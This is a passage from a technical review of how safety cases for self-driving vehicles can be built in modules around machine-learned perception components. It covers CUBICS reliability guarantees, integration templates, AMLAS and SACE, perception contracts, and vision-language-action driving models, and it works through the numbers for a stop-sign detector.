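CUBICS expresses guarantees in subjective logic, a calculus that separates evidence for a claim, evidence against it, and lack of evidence. After *r* hits and *s* misses,

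belief *b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*),

disbelief *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*),

uncertainty *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

The three add up to 1. *W* sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and Herd and colleagues use *W* = 2. The expected success rate is

*E* = *b* + *a* × *u*,

where *a* is the rate that engineers assume before they have any evidence, here 0.5. With these values, *E* is the success rate after adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the data.

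Herd and colleagues applied the method to a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled road images. They used the 10,000 validation images and treated each labelled person as one trial. The detector found 5 people and missed 17 in fog at dawn or dusk. The denominator is 5 + 17 + 2 = 24, so

*b* = 5/24 ≈ 0.208, *d* = 17/24 ≈ 0.708, *u* = 2/24 ≈ 0.083,

*E* = 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25.

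The table shows this result alongside their other results for people. The last column, calculated from the same counts, gives the recall that the detector exceeds with 95% probability if the trials are independent.

| Situation | Hits | Misses | Expected recall | Uncertainty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.64 |
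| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 | 0.54 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 | 0.12 |

The pooled figure of 0.653 is a good estimate for clear days but a very poor one for fog at dawn or dusk. The independence assumption is also doubtful here, because several people can appear in one image, so the 22 people in fog may come from only a handful of images.

Herd and colleagues say developers should improve the model where recall is too low and uncertainty is small, and test more where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is large. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, but an expected recall of 0.25 isn't adequate by any standard in the study. Even the few data available give a 95% probability that recall lies between about 0.10 and 0.44. More testing would narrow that range, but the detector already needs improvement in these conditions. Their other suggestion,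 to restrict the vehicle's use there, fits the numbers better.

The expected value is also a poor guarantee by itself. After 18 hits and no misses, *E* is 19/20 = 0.95, but under the same assumptions there is a 38% chance that the true rate is below 0.95. A module that relies on "at least 95%" needs the lower bound, which reaches 0.95 after about 59 successes.

### Combining the situations

CUBICS also combines the guarantees into one overall figure, weighted by how likely each situation is. For people, the expected recall is 0.653, the same as the pooled figure, but its uncertainty is 21.4 times as large. The ratio is 15.2 for bicycles, 21.0 for trucks and 24.6 for cars. Herd and colleagues take this as evidence that pooling conceals uncertainty and can produce overconfident estimates.

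Simple arithmetic suggests a less interesting explanation, which is that dividing the trials among situations leaves fewer in each. Suppose *nᵢ* of *N* trials fall in situation *i*. The uncertainty there is about 2/*nᵢ* and the situation's weight is *nᵢ*/*N*, so it contributes about 2/*N* to the weighted average. With *k* situations the total is about 2*k*/*N*, which is *k* times the pooled uncertainty of 2/*N*. The study's five weather conditions and three times of day would make 15 situations, and uncertainty about how often each occurs increases the total further. The calculation in subjective logic is more complicated, but a weighted average of this kind accounts for most of the ratio.

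If so, engineers could increase the uncertainty about a hundredfold by sorting the images by the last two digits of their file numbers, which have nothing to do with safety. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how misleading the pooled figure is. The separate guarantees are more useful because engineers can reweight them for a different road. On a route with 90% clear days and 10% fog at dawn or dusk, expected recall would be 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.61. The overall figure of 0.653 reflects the mix of conditions in BDD100K, which no particular vehicle is likely to encounter.

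Herd and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight situations whose failure rates they had set. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates moved towards the true rates and stayed less certain for rare situations. The result confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

### The assumptions behind CUBICS

Each guarantee assumes a roughly constant failure rate within its situation. Herd and colleagues point out that misses may cluster in narrower conditions, such as dark clothing at night, and that overlooking a nearby pedestrian matters more than overlooking a distant one. Dividing situations further helps with the clusters but leaves less data for each one. The 24,650 people in the study would average about 14 for each of the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example. Old results also count as much as new ones, so the estimate responds slowly if performance declines in service.

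The initial assumption, *a*, has more influence where data are scarce. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 moves expected recall from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days, but from 0.22 to 0.28 in fog at dawn or dusk. The study had only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Expected recall for that condition is 0.33, with an uncertainty of 0.67, and the 0.33 comes entirely from the imaginary hit.

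CUBICS multiplies the likelihoods of separate context dimensions to find the likelihood of a situation, which assumes that the dimensions are independent. If 5% of driving takes place in fog and 10% at dawn or dusk, multiplication gives 0.5% for the combination. But if 60% of the driving in fog occurs at dawn or dusk, the true share is 3%, and the overall figure gives this worst situation a sixth of its correct weight. Engineers can avoid this error by counting how often each combination occurs, if they have enough data.

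It may be uncertain whether a vehicle is in fog or only in drizzle, so CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations according to their estimated probabilities. If the vehicle estimates the chance of fog at 0.2 and of clear weather at 0.8, one miss adds 0.2 to the misses in fog and 0.8 to the misses in clear weather. These weights don't take the result into account, although a miss makes fog more likely. With miss rates of 75% in fog and 35% in clear weather, Bayes' rule would raise fog's share of the miss from 0.2 to about 0.35. The simulation recorded the true situation every time and the road images came with weather labels, so neither tested the division of results.

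Herd and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by moving up to half of the results from clear days into harder situations. They report that uncertainty rises with the share of wrong labels, and conclude that mislabelling makes the guarantees less distinct but not overconfident. Their formula implies the opposite for the situation that receives the mislabelled results, because any added result reduces the uncertainty *u*. Moving just 1% of the clear-day results into fog at dawn or dusk doubles its expected recall to 0.51 and cuts its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. At 10%, expected recall is 0.63 and uncertainty is 0.004, so a rare and dangerous situation would look both safe and well tested.

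A safety case that uses CUBICS therefore needs evidence on how often the vehicle mistakes good conditions for bad ones. For rare situations, engineers should check the labels by hand, which is feasible for 22 people but not for 24,650. They also need an argument that the list of situations is complete, because the overall guarantee covers only conditions on the list. The study covers one component, and combining several contracts also raises the problem of failures that components share.

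### An earlier model based on small changes to images

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also weight failure rates by the operational profile, but they divide the inputs differently. Their reliability assessment model estimates the probability that a trained classifier mislabels a random input from real use. This is the quantity in Pai's definition. To calculate it, they consider small regions of the space of possible inputs, or cells. For each cell, engineers estimate the proportion of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and how often inputs from that cell occur in operation. The probability of misclassification is then

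Σ (frequency of cell *c*) × (proportion wrong in cell *c*).

Existing robustness tests often establish only whether a cell contains any input that the classifier gets wrong. Dong and colleagues consider the proportion of such inputs more useful, because hardly any network classifies every small variation of every image correctly and every practical application accepts some risk. Their approach also considers what would happen if the images were slightly different, whereas ordinary testing against an operational profile only counts correct answers.

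The model suits a classifier with few inputs better than a camera-based detector. Splitting each of 100 pixel values into just two ranges gives about 10³⁰ cells, so engineers can examine only a sample and must estimate how often the rest occur. The cells must also be small enough that all images in a cell have the same correct label. CUBICS avoids both difficulties by using situations that people can name, such as thick fog. Engineers can easily write a speed limit for thick fog, which they could not do for a region of pixel values. However, the cells can show that a detector gives the right answer by a narrow margin, which a count of hits and misses cannot. Dong and colleagues tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, but the model assesses only labels, not the positions of bounding boxes.

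### Putting numbers on the argument itself

The figures so far concern how often a component fails. Some researchers also put numbers on how far a reader should believe each claim in an assurance case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives every goal, assumption and piece of evidence in a GSN diagram its own values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Each supporting line also needs a judgement of how far to believe the upper claim if the lower one is true, and another for if it is false. The rule for combining several branches depends on whether the upper claim needs all of them, needs only one, or is supported by each as a separate piece of evidence.

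In the worked example, belief in the three pieces of evidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top goal then has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Complete belief in all the evidence would raise belief in the top goal only to 0.86, because the example allows an uncertainty of 0.05 at every supporting step. The result therefore depends partly on how many steps the argument's author chose to draw.

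Engineers can use such a calculation to find weak points by changing one value and seeing how much the result for the top goal changes. They can repeat this for each new version of a model. Herd and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the rules for combining evidence usually assume independent sources, and that this assumption often fails in real cases because several measures come from the same data set or model. If two reports describe the same 59 successful tests, combining them as independent evidence produces 118 successes and halves the uncertainty without any new tests.

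Graydon and Holloway, two safety researchers at NASA, make the most direct criticism of numerical confidence methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, report that the pair tried to reproduce published examples of these methods and mostly failed or got implausible results. The pair concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. The objection holds even if the mathematics is sound, because the inputs are often one person's estimates and nobody has shown that a belief of 0.74 corresponds to anything observable.

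Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people from their own professional networks who had worked on real assurance cases. Participants most often gained confidence in a case through peer review, by looking for specific reasons to doubt the argument, and by comparing the case with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. The barriers they described to using confidence methods in general included extra work, poor guidance and difficulty interpreting the results. One method in the accompanying literature survey requires a degree of belief for every piece of evidence, another value for every link, and two more settings for every claim with support beneath it. A large case would require hundreds of such judgements.

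These objections are weaker against a measured failure rate. Anyone with the detector and the images can repeat the count, and later driving can show that the prediction was wrong. Kläs and colleagues also argue that leaving known problems, such as wrong labels, out of the calculation makes a system look safer than it is. Other modules rely on numerical limits anyway, because a braking distance can't be compared with "good" detection.

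A measured rate still depends on claims that the tests can't quantify, such as the claim that synthetic fog resembles real fog. It is more useful to publish the rate with its lower bound, sample size and operational profile, and to argue separately that the fog is realistic. A reviewer can then compare the synthetic images with photographs of real fog. If authors instead multiplied the result by their degree of belief in the claim, one might choose 0.8 and another 0.6, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

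## Joining component cases into a system case

The safety case for a vehicle has to support a claim about harm, while the detector's module supports a claim about detections. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give an example of each in argument templates they wrote for the UK's defence research laboratory. The vehicle claim is that a self-driving vehicle crashes at most 89 times per million miles, with 95% confidence. The detector claim is that a detector identifies the traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that the templates do not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

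Engineers who join a component's case to the vehicle's case have five jobs:

1. Match each claim that the vehicle's argument needs to a claim that a component's module offers.
2. Check that the modules agree on the context, including how often each condition occurs.
3. Settle each assumption by finding a module that supports it or by passing it up to the vehicle's case.
4. Test the component on the computer and sensors that it will have in the vehicle.
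5. Argue that the components do not interfere with one another.

Kelly's method covers the first two jobs for claims stated in words, but numerical claims need more care. For example, suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in thick fog. If its developers assume thick fog at 2% of signs, they will calculate an overall miss rate of about 1.4%. If the vehicle's designers expect thick fog at 10% of signs, the rate for the same detector is 2.9%. Both teams list thick fog as part of the ODD, so comparing the wording would not reveal the difference.

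### From missed signs to crashes

Salay and colleagues link claims about detections to claims about crashes through a separate module, for which they provide a template called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception). Its top claim gives an upper bound on the probability that the component's errors cause a crash. The vehicle's argument cites this claim as an away goal, and ISCaP cites claims in the component's own module about its error rates.

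Engineers first list the scenarios in which wrong behaviour by the vehicle would lead to a crash, such as approaching a stop sign while another car crosses the junction. For each scenario, they work out which pattern of errors would cause that behaviour. Here it is a run of missed frames long enough to stop the car from braking in time. The probability of a crash in this scenario is then

*P*(scenario) × *P*(error pattern | scenario) × *P*(crash | scenario and error pattern).

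The middle factor depends on conditions such as weather and light, so engineers calculate it separately for each condition *c* and add the results:

*P*(error pattern | scenario) = Σ *P*(error pattern | scenario, *c*) × *P*(*c* | scenario).

Suppose that 10% of approaches are foggy, and that the detector produces a dangerous run of misses on 1 in 1,000 foggy approaches and 1 in 100,000 clear ones. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000109, which is within the earlier limit of one missed sign in 5,000. If another car is crossing on 10% of approaches and every dangerous run on those approaches causes a crash, the vehicle crashes on about 1 in 92,000 approaches. At 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, that makes between five and six crashes per million miles, which engineers can compare with the limit of 89. Fog accounts for 92% of the total, so improving the detector's performance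 in fog would help most.

The last link, from misses in single frames to consecutive misses, can differ between conditions. Salay and colleagues give the example of a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. They treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by the car's reflective surface are not independent, because the surface stays the same. Even the assumption about rain needs evidence, since a drop on the lens can blur many frames in a row.

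Three other parts of the template need attention from a reviewer:

- **Unlisted scenarios.** ISCaP includes an allowance for crashes outside the listed scenarios. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US catalogue of situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. They acknowledge that this assumes that data on human drivers apply to automated ones. A car that brakes for an advertising board makes a mistake that human drivers rarely make.
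- **Sampling error.** Salay and colleagues add a margin of *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*) to an error rate *m* measured on *N* samples. If the detector makes no errors in the test, *m* and the margin are both zero, however small the test. After 59 successes, the method described earlier gives an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate, and this formula gives 0%.
- **Other components.** The top claim assumes that everything else in the vehicle works as designed. If every component's module makes the same assumption, no module covers a crash that needs two faults, such as a slightly dim camera together with a detector that is weak in low light. Salay and colleagues allow engineers to replace the assumption with a stated failure rate for the camera.

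### Installing the detector: AMLAS stage 6

The final stage of AMLAS deals with assumptions and with tests on the real platform. Paterson and colleagues have engineers begin with a deployment assumptions log, which records the conditions that must hold for the component's case to stay valid. These conditions cover the computer, the type of sensor, the software libraries and the inputs the model will probably receive. The log also records how the system will detect that the component is being used outside its safe scope. The stop-sign detector's log might contain these entries.

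| Assumption | How engineers settle it |
|---|---|
| Every frame stays within the limits for brightness, noise and resolution | The camera's module supports the claim |
| The detector runs on the specified computer | An inspection confirms it |
| The car approaches stop signs at no more than 74 kilometres per hour | The vehicle's case has to limit the car's speed or its choice of roads |
| Thick fog occurs at no more than 2% of signs | Nobody can confirm this before release, so it becomes an assumption of the vehicle's case, and the operator checks it in use |
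| The vehicle uses the same software library as the developers | This is false, so the team has to test the detector again |

An assumption that passes up to the vehicle's case restricts how people may use the vehicle. Somebody also has to check that all such restrictions can be met at the same time. For example, the detector's limit of 74 kilometres per hour would conflict with a route planner that sends the car along faster roads with stop signs.

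Engineers next compare the actual platform with the log. They must show that the system still meets its safety requirements despite any difference, for example with evidence that a newer library version is compatible with the old one. They then write an integration test plan containing the tests, the expected results, and a justification that the tests are sufficient.

In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer is identical to the one in the log but needs a lighter software library, TensorFlow Lite, instead of the TensorFlow library the developers used. Converting the model for TensorFlow Lite makes its weights less precise. If a weight between −1 and 1 has to fit into 8 bits, for instance, it can take only 256 values, about 0.008 apart, and rounding moves it by up to 0.004. One such change hardly matters, but changes to millions of weights in a large network could together push a faint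 detection below the confidence threshold. Paterson and colleagues therefore rerun the verification tests on the vehicle's computer to show that the converted model still allows the system to satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3.

An average score may not be enough for this purpose. If the original model finds the sign in 96% of frames and the converted one finds it in 95.5%, both satisfy SR1. But if thick fog appears in 2% of the frames, all the additional misses could be in those frames, and the converted detector would then miss the sign in an extra quarter of them. The team can check for this by running both models on the same images and examining every frame where they disagree. Any formal proof of robustness concerns the original weights, so engineers have to repeat it or argue that it still applies. Since stored images bypass the vehicle's camera, some of the integration tests should use live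 video.

### Interference on a shared computer

A detector can pass all these tests and still fail when other programs run beside it. Suppose it needs 25 milliseconds per frame when it runs alone on a processor. The camera supplies a frame every 33 milliseconds, so the detector keeps up. When a pedestrian-tracking program shares the processor, the detector needs 60 milliseconds per frame and skips about half of the frames.

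Each label may still be correct, and the measured recall may not change. But in the earlier example, the car had only five frames in which to confirm a sign before it had to brake, and the decision software required three detections. With half of the frames gone, only two or three remain, so even one miss delays the braking.

Evidence for non-interference therefore has to come from the combined system. Engineers can reserve memory and processor time for the detector, then measure its slowest response while every other program runs at full load. Average response times are of little use, as are tests in a cool office if the computer slows down when hot. Busy scenes are especially important to test because a street with many objects can slow the detector, the tracker and the decision software simultaneously.

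The argument holds only for the set of programs in the test. Whoever installs a new entertainment program has to check the reserved resources again, even if no diagram shows a connection between that program and the detector.

### The system-level argument in SACE

AMLAS takes the component's allocated safety requirements as given, and a companion method from the University of York supplies the argument for them. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, latest version July 2026) describes this method.

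The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. One supporting claim covers operation within the defined operating context, and another covers operation outside it, such as when a car meets unexpected snow. For operation within the context, engineers identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which specifies what the system must do to keep those scenarios from causing harm.

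The same argument pattern then repeats at every level of the design. Engineers show that the design meets each safety requirement, either with evidence at that level or by passing more detailed requirements down to the next. For stop signs, the levels might look like this:

- The vehicle stops before it enters a junction with a stop sign.
- The perception system reports every stop sign early enough for comfortable braking.
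- The detector meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.

SACE ends with the requirements for subsystems and with tests of the subsystems and the whole system. AMLAS takes over for the detector.

At every level, engineers must also look for hazards that the design introduces. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that uses cameras to judge its distance from the footpath. The chosen cameras work badly when the sun is bright and low, so the shuttle could drive too close to pedestrians. Engineers could find this hazard only after choosing the cameras.

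Limits found in a component can also lead designers to revise the system's requirements. If no available detector satisfies SR1 in thick fog, the designers may add another sensor or restrict the vehicle's use, then reallocate the requirements among the components. The revised requirements must still trace back to the safe operating concept.

SACE leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to other guidance and doesn't cover safety management after release. It contains short examples instead of a complete case, so it gives little evidence of how well the method works on a real vehicle. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) reports that the certification company DNV, like York, takes a modular approach in DNV-RP-0671, its recommended practice for AI-enabled systems.

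### Changes that the interface does not show

For a conventional component, engineers often aim for a guarantee that holds for every input its interface permits. A sorting program, for example, should sort every list below a certain length, regardless of which lists arrive most often.

The guarantee for a learned component is usually a failure rate, which depends on the distribution of its inputs. The interface limits which frames the camera may send, but not how often it sends each kind. Suppose the camera team installs a stronger noise filter. Every frame still meets the limits for brightness, noise and resolution, so the contract between the two modules appears to hold. But the filter also blurs small, distant signs, and the detector now fails on 8% of frames instead of 4%. This violates SR1, although neither the detector nor the interface has changed.

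Components further down the chain can also change the inputs to earlier ones. If new decision software keeps the car further from the kerb, the camera captures roadside signs from a different angle. Salay and colleagues mention a related case in which designers make the vehicle avoid busy roads because they know its detector performs poorly there. The chance of meeting a busy road then depends on which detector the vehicle has.

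Engineers can reduce this problem by treating the distribution as part of the context. They would record in the detector's interface the exact version of the camera software that produced the test images, and repeat some tests whenever that version changed. This makes the modules less independent than they appear in the diagram. Tighter limits on the frames would also help if they excluded the blurred signs, but someone would first have to discover that blur matters.

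### Errors that components share

Designers often add a second channel so that the vehicle is safe if either one works. Suppose that two detectors, each with its own camera, both miss 5% of stop signs, and the car stops if either reports a sign. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same sign in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. In general, for two channels with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses,

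*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *ρ* = 0.2, this gives 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.012, or 1.2%. This seemingly low correlation makes a joint miss nearly five times as likely as it would be if the misses were independent.

Fog alone can correlate two detectors' errors. Suppose that each detector misses 34% of signs in fog and 1.8% in clear weather, and that 10% of signs are seen in fog. Each then misses 5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both detectors miss the same sign in 0.1 × 0.34² + 0.9 × 0.018² ≈ 1.2% of cases, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 0.25%. Calculating joint misses separately for each condition avoids this underestimate, provided that the list of conditions includes everything that affects both detectors.

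Correlation matters even more when the channels are reliable. If each channel misses only 0.1% of signs and the misses are independent, both miss one sign in a million. At *ρ* = 0.2, both miss about one in 5,000, which is 200 times as many.

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components share limitations and will fail on the same inputs. They suggest using different development teams or giving each component a different specification, and note that ML raises its own questions about diversity. For instance, two teams may train their sign detectors on the same public image collection. If it contains no signs half hidden by snow, both detectors could fail on such signs.

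This is a problem for a modular case because the correlation is not a property of either detector alone. Two suppliers could each measure a 5% miss rate correctly and still not know how often both detectors miss the same sign. The vehicle maker has to test both detectors on the same approaches and record the result in a separate interaction module. CUBICS does not remove the need for this test, because Herd and colleagues leave combining contracts from several components to future work.

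### Monitors around the component

A safety monitor checks a component while the vehicle is driving and triggers a safer action when something looks wrong. The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues combines environmental, health and behaviour guards with recovery actions. In the stop-sign vehicle, the environmental guard could check for thick fog, the health guard for a frozen video stream, and the behaviour guard for a failure to slow down near a junction marked on the vehicle's map.

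Monitors change what the vehicle's case has to establish. The detector may fail, as long as a guard notices and the recovery action is safe. If the detector fails on a fraction *p* of approaches and the monitor catches a fraction *k* of those failures in time, the vehicle is left with

*p* × (1 − *k*).

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 90%, the result is 0.1%. Engineers have to measure *k* on approaches where the detector fails. A monitor that works on 90% of all approaches could still miss most of the detector's failures, for instance if fog causes both to fail.

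Under SACE, a monitor should be independent of the components it checks, but it may use the same inputs, so a dirty lens could make both fail. A map still shows a junction when the lens is dirty or there is fog, but it won't show a temporary stop sign at roadworks. The map and a component trained on images can also fail together if a newly built junction is missing from both the map and the training images.

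Recovery actions also need their own argument. Braking hard whenever the monitor flags uncertainty could cause rear-end collisions. A safeguard can also introduce the failure it should prevent, as when SMIRK's anomaly filter rejected thousands of correct detections of a construction worker. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore include a separate claim to justify how the guards work together.

### Requirements as contracts

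Burton and colleagues apply the software engineers' idea of design by contract to ML components, as *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) explains. For a model *M*, a contract with assumptions *A* and guarantees *G* has the form

for every input *x*, if *A*(*x*) holds, then *G*(*x*, *M*(*x*)) holds.

For example, *A* might state that a clean, undamaged sign stands within 80 metres in daylight, and *G* might state that the detector locates it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues say the aim is to let engineers verify a system in parts. Once engineers trust the contract, they can analyse the rest of the vehicle without running the neural network.

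The reasoning from the contract to the vehicle can be exact, but showing that the component meets the contract requires evidence. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that in most applications engineers cannot specify the correct output for every possible input. They have to infer that the condition holds from how developers built the system and how well it performs. A detector that misses even one suitable sign breaks the condition above, so a realistic guarantee has to allow for a rate of failures, and the difficulties with distributions and shared errors then apply here too.

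Contracts can still help engineers choose the right requirement. *Pacti* (2023) presents a software tool for this. In one example, a car approaches a crosswalk, and its controller reacts to the kind of object that the detector reports. The tool uses a contract for the whole car and another for the controller to calculate the contract that the detector must fulfil. This contract sets a minimum true positive rate, the share of objects of each kind that the detector must recognise. Calculating the threshold this way is more direct than choosing a mean average precision of 0.90 and checking afterwards whether it is high enough. The result still depends on the model of the car, including its assumptions about errors in successive frames.

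### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how wrong a perception component may be in each state of the vehicle. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a component *h* that estimates something about the true state *x*, such as the distance to the car in front, in an environment *e*. The contract *M* assigns a set of permitted estimates to every state. It must satisfy two conditions throughout a set *R* of safe states:

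- **Conformance:** the estimate *h*(*x*, *e*) always belongs to *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** whichever permitted estimate the controller receives, its next action keeps the vehicle in *R*.

For the stop-sign vehicle, *R* could contain every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop at the line. The contract might permit errors of up to 10% in the estimated distance to the sign, so at 50 metres any estimate between 45 and 55 metres is acceptable. Engineers would then have to prove that the car still stops in time when every estimate is 10% too long.

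Researchers have proved correctness for vision-based lane keeping, among other systems. Conformance is harder to prove because a camera image depends on the surroundings in complicated ways, and Miao and colleagues say that researchers check it only against data. The argument therefore has the form "if the component's errors stay within these limits, the vehicle is safe". A proof supports the implication, and test results support the condition. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) compares this approach with methods that calculate the weakest assumption about an ML component under which the rest of the system still meets its requirements. With either approach, the component's developers learn which errors the system can tolerate.

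Miao and colleagues also use contracts to correct errors while the vehicle is driving. The true distance is then unknown, so they work backwards from the contract to find the states that could have produced the estimate. With errors of up to 10%, an estimate of 50 metres could mean a true distance between about 45 and 56 metres. The controller then acts on the most dangerous possibility, here 45 metres.

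Miao and colleagues tested this on adaptive cruise control in a simulator. In 45 scenarios, the original system violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73%, and lengthened the journeys in the corrected scenarios by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to estimates outside the limits. Another neural network learned the reversed contract from data, so the safeguard also depends on a learned component and on how well its training data represent the road.

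The method suits measurement errors better than missed signs. If the contract permits the detector to report no sign when one is 20 metres away, correctness fails, because the controller has no reason to brake. If the contract forbids this, a detector that misses the sign in 5% of frames does not conform. The engineers would instead have to apply the contract to the tracked output over several frames and show that long runs of misses cannot occur.

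### Driving models with no internal boundary

All these methods need a boundary at which engineers can observe the component's output. Some driving systems have no such boundary between the camera and the driving commands. *Vision-language-action* models, for example, turn images and text into driving actions, often with a written explanation. They may never produce anything that corresponds to "there is a stop sign 50 metres ahead".

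*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives a simulated car from camera images and accepts instructions in ordinary language. Instructions create a new hazard because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it.

Yu and colleagues' method, RAISE, starts with a standard automotive hazard analysis. They list five functions of SimLingo, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving scenarios, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For each scenario, they consider what happens if a function fails, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result is. They extend the usual analysis by recording what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

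The results fill two GSN patterns. One supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Both are necessary because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first. Each pattern divides its claim by driving scenario, so engineers can look for evidence about intersections and reversing separately. At a stop sign, for example, the car should reject "keep going" while another vehicle is crossing, but accept "turn left here" if it first stops and waits for a gap.

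This division makes the argument easier to read and shows which claims still lack evidence, but it does not limit the effects of a change as a separate detector module can. The same network handles all nine scenarios, so retraining it to reverse more safely could change how it behaves at intersections, and every test result has to be checked again. The scenarios also overlap, since a car that overtakes may change lanes and speed up at the same time. The context of the top claim limits it to the CARLA driving simulator, so the case does not support a claim about real roads.

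The written explanations are a second output of the model, so they do not by themselves replace the missing boundary. A car that outputs "stopping for the sign" may have stopped because the vehicle in front did. Engineers could use the explanation as an interface only if they showed that the car's actions depend on it.

### General-purpose AI systems

The boundaries are even less clear for systems built on general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give three reasons why traditional safety cases do not fit them well:

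- Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, so they can't list all its functions and failures beforehand.
- Many tasks have no agreed correct answer against which to measure errors.
- An outside company may update the model without the system owner's control, so the tested configuration may not stay fixed.

Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and four patterns that combine them. The patterns cover abilities that emerge during evaluation, comparisons with an existing system where no correct answer is available, repeated updates, and decisions based on a risk threshold. Their example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Its owners could argue, for instance, that the system makes no more serious errors than the existing procedure. That claim is easier to support than one about absolute accuracy, but it is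 only as reassuring as the existing procedure, which may never have had a safety case.

The pieces of such a case are modular in the sense that authors can reuse and combine them. But Lee and colleagues intend their categories to overlap, so a category doesn't correspond to a part of the system that engineers can test or replace separately. Authors can still divide the case in at least four ways when a system has no clear internal boundary.

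| Division | Example for an end-to-end driving model | What the modules still share |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Obeying stop signs; rejecting dangerous instructions | The same network supports every claim |
| Hazards | Running a stop sign; braking without cause | Retraining can affect every hazard |
| Safeguards | A separate emergency brake with its own radar and computer | The driving model determines when the brake has to act |
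| Lifecycle stages | Data collection; training; tests; installation | A new model needs new results from most stages |

Safeguards come closest to the independence that Kelly wanted from a module. The emergency brake has its own hardware and its own tests, and most of its evidence remains valid after developers retrain the driving model. But the brake's team may have tested it on cars approaching junctions at 50 kilometres per hour. If the retrained model approaches at 60, the brake needs about 44% more distance to stop the car, and the vehicle's assurance case has to show that this distance is available.

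## Adding claims about fairness, security and other grounds for trust

A safety case could show that the stop-sign vehicle rarely crashes, but people near its route could still have reasonable complaints. The vehicle's cameras film pedestrians without their consent, and its detectors may protect some pedestrians less well than others. To argue that the vehicle is acceptable to the people it affects, as well as acceptably safe, engineers have to add claims about who benefits from it and who bears the remaining risk.

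### Trustworthiness and trust

Trustworthiness is a property of a system and of the organisations that build and run it, whereas trust is people's attitude towards them. Passengers may trust an unreliable car because it drives smoothly, and residents may distrust a reliable one because another company once hid a crash.

An assurance case can support a claim about trustworthiness, such as "the vehicle stops for pedestrians of every group in the ODD". A survey in which 80% of passengers say they trust the vehicle is not evidence for this claim. Trust matters to the safety argument where safety depends on what people do, since a remote operator who trusts the car too much, for example, may respond late to a warning.

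In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) describe assurance as a way to build trust by measuring, evaluating and communicating a system's properties. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) do not include trust among their principles, but they expect a system that satisfied those principles to give people good grounds for trust.

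### An ethics argument above the safety case

Porter and colleagues' PRAISE pattern comes from the University of York and uses GSN. Its top claim is that using a system for its intended purpose and in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. This means the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The word "reasonably" is essential because people can object to any decision. Five modules support the top claim.

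| Module | Claim | What authors record |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The system benefits identified groups | The kind, likelihood and importance of each benefit to each group |
| Harm | It causes no unjustified harm | The kind, likelihood and severity of each remaining risk to each group |
| Human autonomy | It places no undue constraint on people | Any nudging, deception, lack of consent or loss of physical control |
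| Justice | Benefits, risks and constraints fall equitably on everyone affected | The trade-offs and the agreement on them |
| Transparency | People have the information they need to check the other claims | Design decisions and explanations of the system's outputs |

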